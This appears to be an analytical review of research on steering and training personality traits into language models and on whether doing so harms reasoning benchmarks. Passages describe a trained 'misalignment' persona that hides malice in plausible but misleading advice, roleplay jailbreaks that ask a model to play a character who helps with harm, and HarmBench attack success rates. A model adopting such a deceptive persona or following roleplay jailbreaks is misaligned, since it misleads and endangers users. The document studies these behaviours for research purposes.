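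Each character begins as a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as a humorous assistant's statement that it isn't afraid to tease gently. A larger model reads the constitution and answers prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts in its usual way. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on these pairs, making the in-character answer more likely relative to the plain one. In a second stage, the model writes 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on those.

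The researchers trained eleven personas but tested only three for ability. "Flourishing" is candid and puts humanity's interests first, "loving" is gentle and validating, and "misalignment" hides malice in advice that looks helpful. The table shows how many percentage points their scores changed after training.

| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
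| Llama 3.1 8B, flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misalignment | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, misalignment | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
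| Gemma 3 4B, loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, misalignment | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misalignment persona caused notable changes. That is about right for the overall averages, which rose 0.2 points with the two benevolent personas and fell 5.8 with the misaligned one. But some individual scores changed much more. With both benevolent personas, Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA, well outside the reported error, and gained about 10 on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. The misaligned Qwen also gained 7.7 on WinoGrande, so the gain isn't specific to any one character.

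As Maiya and colleagues explain, the losses from misalignment come from the training data. The constitution includes an instruction to give information that sounds plausible but may mislead, so many of the training examples contain subtle errors. Getting things wrong is therefore part of this trait, as it is with carelessness. The losses were surprisingly uneven. The misaligned Llama lost 13.5 points on MMLU, while the misaligned Qwen lost only 0.6 points there but 19.1 on TruthfulQA. Qwen evidently kept most of its knowledge but became much more likely to endorse common falsehoods.

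The researchers scored all five tests from the probabilities of ready-made answers, so they could have missed damage to written reasoning. The MMLU scores also have standard errors of more than 3 points, so a drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

### When a trained trait goes with better scores

The most direct test of the Big Five comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*. They wanted training text that reflects how people with a given personality write, so they began with 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' trait scores. For each trait, they fine-tuned a small "expert" model on the posts. The expert then influenced a larger model as it wrote dialogue:

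z = z(base) + γ · z(expert)

Each z lists a model's scores for every possible next token, and γ, here 0.5, sets the expert's weight. This method produced 100,000 short replies, with 10,000 for the high end and 10,000 for the low end of each trait.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights on these replies, using either DPO or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the examples. The table gives the 70B model's scores. "All tests" averages five areas: social reasoning, mathematics, resistance to false claims, common sense and general knowledge. Mathematics combines GSM8K with the multiple-choice test MathQA. Before this training, the model scored 54.5 on all tests and 59.8 on mathematics.

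| Trait | All tests, SFT, high | All tests, SFT, low | Mathematics, SFT, high | Mathematics, SFT, low | Mathematics, DPO, high | Mathematics, DPO, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 60.5 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.9 | 56.9 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 54.4 |
| Extraversion | 60.0 | 61.1 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Agreeableness | 60.4 | 57.2 | 65.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
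| Neuroticism | 58.7 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 22.1 | 62.5 |

All ten SFT models scored higher on average than the untrained model, including those trained to be careless or neurotic. It seems unlikely that every personality improves reasoning. Most of the gain came from common sense, where the untrained model scored 53.7 and the SFT models scored 73 to 80. But the untrained model also reached about 70 when a prompt told it to have high or low openness. Its score without a prompt probably understates what it can do, so comparing the two ends of a trait is more informative.

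The results were clearest for conscientiousness and neuroticism. With SFT, the conscientious model scored 4.0 points higher than the careless one across all tests, and the calm model scored 2.5 points higher than the neurotic one. DPO and plain prompting gave differences in the same direction. The results for agreeableness were less consistent, as the agreeable model scored 6.3 points higher in mathematics with SFT but 2.1 points lower with DPO. For extraversion, the SFT difference was only about a point.

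Li and colleagues note that these patterns partly match the correlations between personality and ability in people. The training text suggests a simpler explanation. In one sample dialogue, a friend asks how the speaker feels after some trouble. The conscientious speaker proposes reviewing what happened to avoid a repeat, while the careless speaker wants to forget about it and get a drink. A model trained on thousands of such replies learns either to examine problems or to drop them, depending on the character. This difference carried over to mathematics scores even though the replies contain no mathematics.

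The neurotic DPO model's score of 22.1 needs a different explanation. The SFT model trained for the same trait scored 59.4, so neuroticism need not destroy mathematical ability. The untrained model also fell to 29.1 when a prompt told it to be highly neurotic. Perhaps the models wavered between answers, or surrounded their answers with so much anxious text that the marking program missed them. Li and colleagues also named the trait and its level in the prompt when they tested the trained models, so the scores show the combined effect of training and prompting. A developer who trained the trait in but left it out of the prompt might get different scores.

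### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Preventative steering is a way to train a model on data without it absorbing the character that comes with that data. Researchers add the direction for the *unwanted* trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then remove it when training ends.

Suppose matching the training examples requires a trait level of 3. Without steering, training has to change the weights until they produce a level of 3. If steering supplies 2 during training, the weights only need to produce 1, and the model is left with 1 when steering stops. Nothing is added to the finished model's activations, so it should avoid the damage that steering does during use.

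Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared preventative steering with ordinary steering, using hallucination as the unwanted trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. The model can't easily distinguish a new fact from an invented one, so training it to state new facts may also make it more likely to make things up. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination.

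Both methods could bring hallucination back to its original level, but subtracting the hallucination vector during use, with a coefficient of 2, cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering, with a coefficient of 1.25, left accuracy on those facts at 79% and MMLU scores almost unchanged. The comparison is fair because Chen and Arditi matched the two methods on the level of hallucination, not on the coefficient. Even at 37% accuracy, the model may have retained the other facts but become less likely to state what it had learned recently, which is close to what subtracting a hallucination vector should do.

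They also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data, and MMLU scores again barely changed. So a developer could probably use it as a precaution without reducing general knowledge, at least in this model.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B for sycophancy and hallucination, with coefficients from 0 to 3. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series and the outputs stayed coherent, but refusals changed. The table shows how often harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded after training on data that encourages hallucination.

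| Model | No preventative steering | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

This improvement in safety was unintended. Tang and colleagues think the steering may largely have undone harm from the training data, which had made all three models much more likely to comply. With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and inconsistent. On Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded slightly more often (11.9% compared with 8.2%), while compliance with unsafe requests fell on another benchmark.

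The audit's flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence that preventative steering preserves ability than they appear, because the steering often failed to keep the trait out. Even at the highest steering coefficient, the hallucination score stayed between 70 and 95%. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may be why their results differ so much. Each figure also comes from a single training run. There is good evidence that preventative steering preserves the abilities MMLU measures, but none yet on whether it preserves the ability to work through long derivations, because neither team gave the models a mathematics test with written working.

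## Does separation improve in larger models?

Most experiments on personality and reasoning use models with fewer than 15 billion weights, which researchers can download and run cheaply. Many everyday assistants are much larger. Wang, whose Soul Engine had half a billion weights, predicted that personality would separate more cleanly from reasoning as models grew, but there are also good reasons to expect the opposite.

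### More room or more crowding

Larger models usually have wider activations, which could leave more room to keep features apart. A feature is anything the model represents, such as whether a text is in French or sarcastic. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a language model probably has to represent far more than a few thousand features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

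For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so activating one feature at strength 1 adds −0.5 to the readings of the other two. The overlap does no harm if negative readings don't affect later layers, or if the features are rarely active together.

If a model can tolerate small overlaps, extra width helps a great deal. One can pick roughly

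N = exp(dε²/4)

directions at random and still expect every pair to have a cosine between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions when an activation has 4,096 numbers, and nearly 800 million when it has 8,192.

But a larger model may use the extra room to store more features and combine more of them in each calculation. Suppose a calculation depends on m features, and a trait direction of length 1 overlaps with each of them by chance. In a model with d numbers per activation, steering with a coefficient of α then disturbs the calculation by about α√(m/d). With α = 1 and m = 100, the disturbance is 0.33 when d = 896 and 0.11 when d = 8,192. If the larger model used 914 features for the same calculation, the disturbance would be 0.33 again.

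The overlaps between features in a trained model may not be random. A flippant tone and long division seldom occur together in text, so their features could overlap without raising the training loss much. Steering the model to be flippant while it does long division would then interfere with the division. Measuring the angles between features wouldn't show whether larger models separate personality from reasoning better, because even random directions get closer to right angles as models get wider.

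Size could also strengthen the link that imitation creates between character and competence. A small model imitating a careless pupil may only sound careless, while a larger one may also reproduce the mistakes such a pupil would make.

### Five sizes of Qwen2.5

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* compares the effect of Big Five traits across model sizes. It tests the high and low ends of each trait on IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH, GSM8K and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. It uses four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different families (Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5) and five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion.

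Instead of adding a direction to the residual stream, they changed individual neurons, the units inside each layer's MLP. First they measured how often each neuron was active in text that expressed a trait strongly and in text that expressed its opposite. Neurons whose rates differed by more than a set threshold formed a positive set and a negative set for that trait. To induce the trait, the researchers raised each neuron i in the positive set,

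h'ᵢ = hᵢ + α · h(ref)

where h(ref) is a reference activation, and suppressed the neurons in the negative set. Every model answered the same questions with and without this change and always chose the most likely next word, so random word choice cannot explain the differences.

In the four models of similar size, every persona raised the average IFEval score, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. Every persona lowered BBH in all four models. Low extraversion lowered it by an average of 39.5 points, from about 62% without steering to about 22%. A loss that large may mean that the models were no longer producing coherent text.

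On GPQA and MuSR, whether a persona helped or hurt varied more from model to model. The researchers measured consistency as the share of models whose score moved in the same direction as the average, and that share was about 0.75. They conclude that expert knowledge depends more on the particular model than reasoning does. But if the four scores had risen and fallen at random, the share would still average about two-thirds, so 0.75 is weak evidence of any consistent effect.

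Across the Qwen2.5 sizes, personas affected BBH and GSM8K scores most at 7 billion parameters. These effects shrank sharply at 14 billion, nearly to the level of noise. The effect on IFEval stayed large at every size. The researchers infer that larger models develop ways of reasoning that personas disturb less, while their style remains easy to change.

### Is the effect due to personality?

The outgoing and solitary personas, and the dependable and careless ones, all raised IFEval scores by similar amounts, although opposite personalities should have different effects. No two conditions differed by more than 4.2 points on average, so the average gain was at least 10.9 points for every persona. Changing the neurons seems to have raised the scores regardless of the trait. Altering an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would help test this, but the study describes no such control.

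The difference between the two ends of a trait better measures the trait's own effect. Averaged over models and benchmarks, high openness scored 11.2 points above low openness, and high extraversion 10.4 points above low extraversion. The gap was 6.5 points for agreeableness, 5.8 for conscientiousness and −1.9 for neuroticism. These gaps could reflect personality, but they could also arise if one end of a trait required changing more neurons, or more important ones. Comparisons with random sets of neurons of matching sizes would help distinguish these explanations too.

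The gaps also matched the direction predicted from human psychology in 14 of 19 comparisons. But high openness and high extraversion did better on nearly every benchmark, so each additional match for those traits adds little evidence.

A second experiment by the same team, on Llama-3-8B, tried to choose a suitable persona for each question. The system found the most similar earlier question, tried every persona that had solved it, and counted a success if any of them solved the new question. This method scored 78.7% on MuSR, against 54.1% for the best fixed condition, but it allowed several attempts at a multiple-choice question. On GSM8K it scored 67.2%, below the unsteered model's 72.2%. That difference could be noise, because the GSM8K sample had just 131 questions, but there is no sign that any choice of persona improves mathematics.

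### How much the 14B result shows

The unsteered scores of the five Qwen2.5 models, in per cent, affect how we should read the trend.

| Weights | BBH | GSM8K | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.7 | 14.1 | 30.1 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6 | 38.4 | 27.5 | 21.3 |
| 3 billion | 50.4 | 66.2 | 22.8 | 37.5 |
| 7 billion | 66.7 | 81.6 | 27.7 | 44.6 |
| 14 billion | 78.2 | 89.6 | 31.5 | 41.4 |

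The chart of effects by size uses percentage points, so a model that solves few problems without steering can lose only a few points. If steering made every model fail half the GSM8K problems it had solved, the smallest model would lose 7 points and the 7-billion-weight model would lose 41. The effect may therefore grow up to 7 billion weights for little more reason than that the larger models start with higher scores. This does not explain why the effect drops at 14 billion, since that model had the highest starting score.

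GPQA has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. With 448 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. Most of the models score close to chance, and the smallest outscored the 7-billion-parameter model, so GPQA can hardly show whether a persona damages their reasoning.

The IFEval scores look too low. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on every other benchmark but worse on this one, and the best persona raised Llama-3-8B's score from 39.9% to 62.5%. A fault in the prompts or scoring may have lowered the unsteered scores, and steering may have happened to correct it. Comparing the unsteered scores with those published by the models' developers would be a useful check.

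The evidence that reasoning becomes more robust with scale therefore comes from one model in one family. The study also doesn't report trait strength by model size, so the 14-billion-parameter model may have kept its reasoning scores because its reasoning was separate from its personality, or because its personality barely changed. Its IFEval score did change, which shows that the intervention affected its behaviour, but IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as word limits and doesn't measure traits such as extraversion.

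### Do larger models resist steering?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering weakened as models grew. They extracted a direction for refusing harmful requests from three Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They then added or subtracted it at one layer at a time and recorded how often the model chose the refusal from two possible answers. To the largest effects they fitted the curve

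y = 0.081 + 2.4 · exp(−0.42x)

where x is the number of weights in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. The curve has three adjustable numbers and fits only three models, so its close fit is no reason to trust it for other sizes.

Ali and colleagues suggest that a larger model does more computation after the steered layer, which weakens the vector's effect. They also found that the best layers for adding and subtracting the vector were two layers apart in the smallest model, one apart in the middle one and identical in the largest. They think this could be a sign of superposition, with larger models arranging features more distinctly, but a pattern this small in three models could easily be chance. The experiment shows resistance to steering, but because they did not test the models' abilities, it doesn't show whether reasoning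 would have survived stronger steering.

A later comparison suggests that a larger model may simply need that stronger steering. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights toward the Big Five traits and several other targets, including honesty and power-seeking. They built each steering vector from multiple-choice questions and tested it on similar ones. Steering strengthened the intended behaviour at coefficients up to about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one. The peak effect was the same in both, and Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's curve of effect against coefficient as a horizontally stretched version of the smaller model's.

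Coherence also declined more slowly in the larger model as the coefficient rose, and Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage from steering. But if the larger model needs three times the coefficient to produce the same trait, a slower decline per unit of coefficient is not in itself an advantage.

Hao and colleagues' MMLU scores suggest that separation is worse in the larger model. At a coefficient of 2, with vectors averaged from 89 pairs of examples, the score rose by 3.7% in the smaller model and fell by 8.4% in the larger one. With a vector from a single pair, which would contain a lot of noise, the scores fell by 30.7% and 60.0%. The larger model lost more even though a coefficient of 2 was only a third of the way through its useful range. The 60.0% loss is too large to be sampling noise, but the 3.7% gain may be noise because they used MMLU's development set, which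 has just five questions per subject.

In both models, these vectors also had no obvious effect on traits when the questions looked like ordinary user requests. MMLU questions also differ from the questions used to produce the vectors. The losses may therefore have occurred without any change in personality, which would make them weak evidence about whether personality and reasoning are separate.

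### Comparing sizes at equal trait change

To distinguish separation from resistance, a researcher has to compare the loss of ability at the same change in the trait. Let T(α) be the change in the trait at coefficient α, and L(α) the loss of ability. For each model, the cost of a trait change t is

C(t) = L(α), where α is the coefficient that gives T(α) = t

Suppose a steering coefficient of 2 raises a small model's extraversion by 2 points on a five-point scale and lowers its mathematics score by 6 points. In a large model, the same coefficient raises extraversion by 0.7 points and lowers the score by 2. The smaller loss may only reflect the smaller change in extraversion. If the researcher raises the large model's coefficient to 6, its extraversion also rises by 2 points, and the two models can be compared. A total loss of only 2 points in mathematics would then be evidence that the trait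 was better separated from mathematical ability in the large model, whereas a loss of 6 would mean that the model was merely less sensitive to steering.

A fair comparison also has to allow for differences in ability between the models. A 6-point loss is a larger share of a 20% score than of a 90% score, and a model with a very high score may have a lot of spare ability on easy problems. One solution is to take problems that both models solve reliably without steering and count how many each fails when steered. Random vectors that disturb each model equally would show how much of the loss comes from general damage. Raj's method of finding the strongest steering within a fixed loss could serve the same purpose, but the four models Raj tested were about the same size.

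Wu and Henriksson's steering changed scores more in the smaller of two Qwen3 models, and *Mind the Performance Gap* reports a bigger loss of accuracy in the smaller of two Llama models. Neither comparison controls for how much the intended behaviour changed, so the larger models' scores may have changed less only because their behaviour was harder to change.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, come closer to such a comparison, since they scored the strength of the behaviour and the quality of the text together. They steered OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion weights toward sycophancy, toxicity, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source. They scaled three scores to run from 0 to 1, for the behaviour (s), coherence (c) and variety of wording (d), and combined them in a harmonic mean:

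H = 3 / (1/s + 1/c + 1/d)

A harmonic mean penalises a low score on any one measure. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a harmonic mean of 0.4, so a method cannot score well by producing a strong behaviour in incoherent text.

The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, and the larger one in 2. This counts against the idea that behaviours are easier to change without side effects in larger models. However, the comparison does not test reasoning, and the behaviours are faults rather than personality traits. Deshpande and colleagues also added a vector at every layer. Larger models usually have more layers, so the larger model may have been steered more strongly overall at the same coefficient. They limit their conclusion about size to OLMo.

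Among much smaller models, steering seems to get easier with size. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, on 23 concepts such as which continent a country is in. The number of concepts that steering could change rose from 5 to 9, and the average change in the probability of the target word rose from 0.011 to 0.037. Most of the improvement occurred by 2.8 billion weights.

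Billa explains this with the logit lens, which takes activations from an earlier layer and converts them into word probabilities using the model's final step. If the right word already ranks first there, the concept lies along directions that the output step can use, and adding a vector should work well. The lens's average accuracy, measured at each concept's best layer, rose from 5.5% to 11.8% over the five models. This is some evidence that features become cleaner with size, at least in small models.

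Billa also divided the effect of steering by the disturbance it caused on 50 unrelated prompts, which is close to measuring side effects at equal change. Concepts that were easier to read with the logit lens tended to have higher ratios, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 in three models. These correlations compare concepts within a model, so they don't show that the ratios improve with size, even though the readings do. The result also may not apply to personality traits, which are much more complex than concepts with one-word answers.

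These findings are compatible if steerability depends on what a model has learned as well as on its size. A very small model may not represent a concept, while a larger one may represent it but have a strong default that is hard to shift. Training also matters. Zeng and colleagues found that steering could strengthen 16 of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B but only 7 of 18 in gpt-oss-20b. In gpt-oss-20b, seven traits were already strong without steering, compared with three in Qwen3-8B, and four did not respond to steering. The models come from different companies with different training methods, so the difference may not be due to size.

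### Character space in models of 27 to 70 billion weights

The best evidence on whole personas in larger models comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, the researchers gave the model five system prompts and 240 questions. They then averaged the activations from responses that played the role convincingly to get a vector for that role.

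They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The direction that accounted for the most variation was similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, close to the default Assistant, and characters such as a bard, a ghost and a trickster were at the other. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" fell at the Assistant end, opposite "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter".

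The largest difference between characters in these models is therefore partly a difference in how the characters approach a task. Moving a model toward the bard would also move it away from the roles and traits we associate with careful analysis. We would expect this if character and competence overlap, but it shows only which descriptions lie close together, and a model moved far toward the bard could still solve an equation correctly.

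The components of persona space also explained between 19.4 and 33.6% of the variation in activations across 18,777 responses from everyday chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. But persona space may reflect some content too, because a model playing a ghost talks about different things from one playing a reviewer, and a role vector can capture that difference in subject matter along with the character.

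The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors. Lu and colleagues tracked the models' positions along it in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end, while discussions of emotional problems or of the model's own nature moved them away from it. The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's next position. A mathematics question is a bounded, technical request, so it may pull a model back toward its default character before any steering begins.

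### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to stop models from drifting out of character. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for the activation's position along the axis:

h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, with length 1, and τ is the minimum. Suppose v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. The activation (3, 5) has a component of 3 along v, which is above the minimum, so the formula leaves it unchanged. The activation (0.5, 5) has a component 1.5 below the minimum, so it becomes (2, 5). Ordinary steering would add the same amount to both.

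They tested capping with 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. These prompts told the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. At the best settings for Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K or EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly.

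This is a better test of reasoning than the multiple-choice tests in most of the Big Five experiments because it uses 1,000 GSM8K problems. If 5% of the answers had changed between right and wrong, the margin of error would be about ±1.4 points. The result shows that developers can intervene strongly against unwanted characters in models of 32 and 70 billion weights while the models keep solving school mathematics problems.

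But Lu and colleagues chose the settings for this outcome. They tried different groups of layers and different minimums, plotted the reduction in harm against the total change in benchmark scores, and picked a setting that balanced the two well. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They checked the chosen settings on example conversations, but new benchmark questions would have been a stronger test of ability, since most of Raj's strictest settings failed on new questions. Adding up the changes across benchmarks can also hide a loss on one test behind a gain on another.

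Capping also restores the model's default persona rather than giving it a new one. On a mathematics problem, the model is probably already acting as the Assistant, so capping changes little. The stable scores therefore don't settle whether character and reasoning can be separated. Even if the two were entangled, keeping a model in the character its developers trained for problem-solving should not hurt its reasoning. A more revealing experiment would push the same models toward the bard or the trickster by a measured amount and run GSM8K again.

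Settings that work in English may not suit other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate English extractions had a cosine of 0.969. The Swahili extractions were noisier, but two of them still had a cosine of 0.886, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

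The minimum that Lu and colleagues set also does not transfer to other languages. The model's average default state was above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages. Capping would therefore alter ordinary responses in those languages, including answers to mathematics questions, and the English benchmark results do not show that this would be harmless. Yoo and colleagues measured the geometry and the rate of harmful responses, but did not measure reasoning.

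### Above 70 billion weights and in other kinds of model

None of the steering experiments above used a model with more than 70 billion weights. Lu and colleagues note that their three models are not frontier models, that all are dense (they use all their weights for every token), and that none of the tests involved reasoning training or a thinking mode. Results from these models may not hold for the systems companies now sell.

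In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. The router bases its choice on the activation, so steering could change which experts are used. Suppose two experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, and the router picks the higher. A trait vector that lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1 would make the router pick the second expert instead. A small amount of steering could therefore affect reasoning suddenly, or not at all if the scores were far apart.

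When Wu and Henriksson steered gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, toward evil, its reasoning score fell sharply. A result from one model is not enough to tell whether the router, the reasoning training or the trait caused the drop.

Models that write long chains of thought give errors more chances to build up. If steering added a 0.1% chance of an uncorrected mistake to each step, a 100-step solution would avoid such mistakes about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step solution only about 37% of the time. But these models often check their work and can recover from a mistake. The chain of thought may also counteract the steering. When Zeng and colleagues took an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b and applied it to the original, the trait appeared, but the remaining refusals showed up inside the chain of thought. In work on confidence, Cheng and colleagues showed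 that steering can shorten the reasoning of 32-billion-parameter models with a small loss of accuracy, but confidence is not one of the Big Five traits.

Outside researchers generally cannot read or change the activations of closed models such as GPT-4o, so they rely on prompts and whatever fine-tuning the company allows. The warmth experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini show that changing a closed model's personality can affect its answers, but they do not show whether the trait and the reasoning share directions in the model's activations.

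Outsiders could still compare closed models of different sizes at equal trait change by adjusting the prompts until judges rated the models equally extraverted. They would need harder problems than GSM8K, because Qwen2.5-14B already solves about 90% of it. A stronger model could lose some reasoning ability and still get nearly every answer right.
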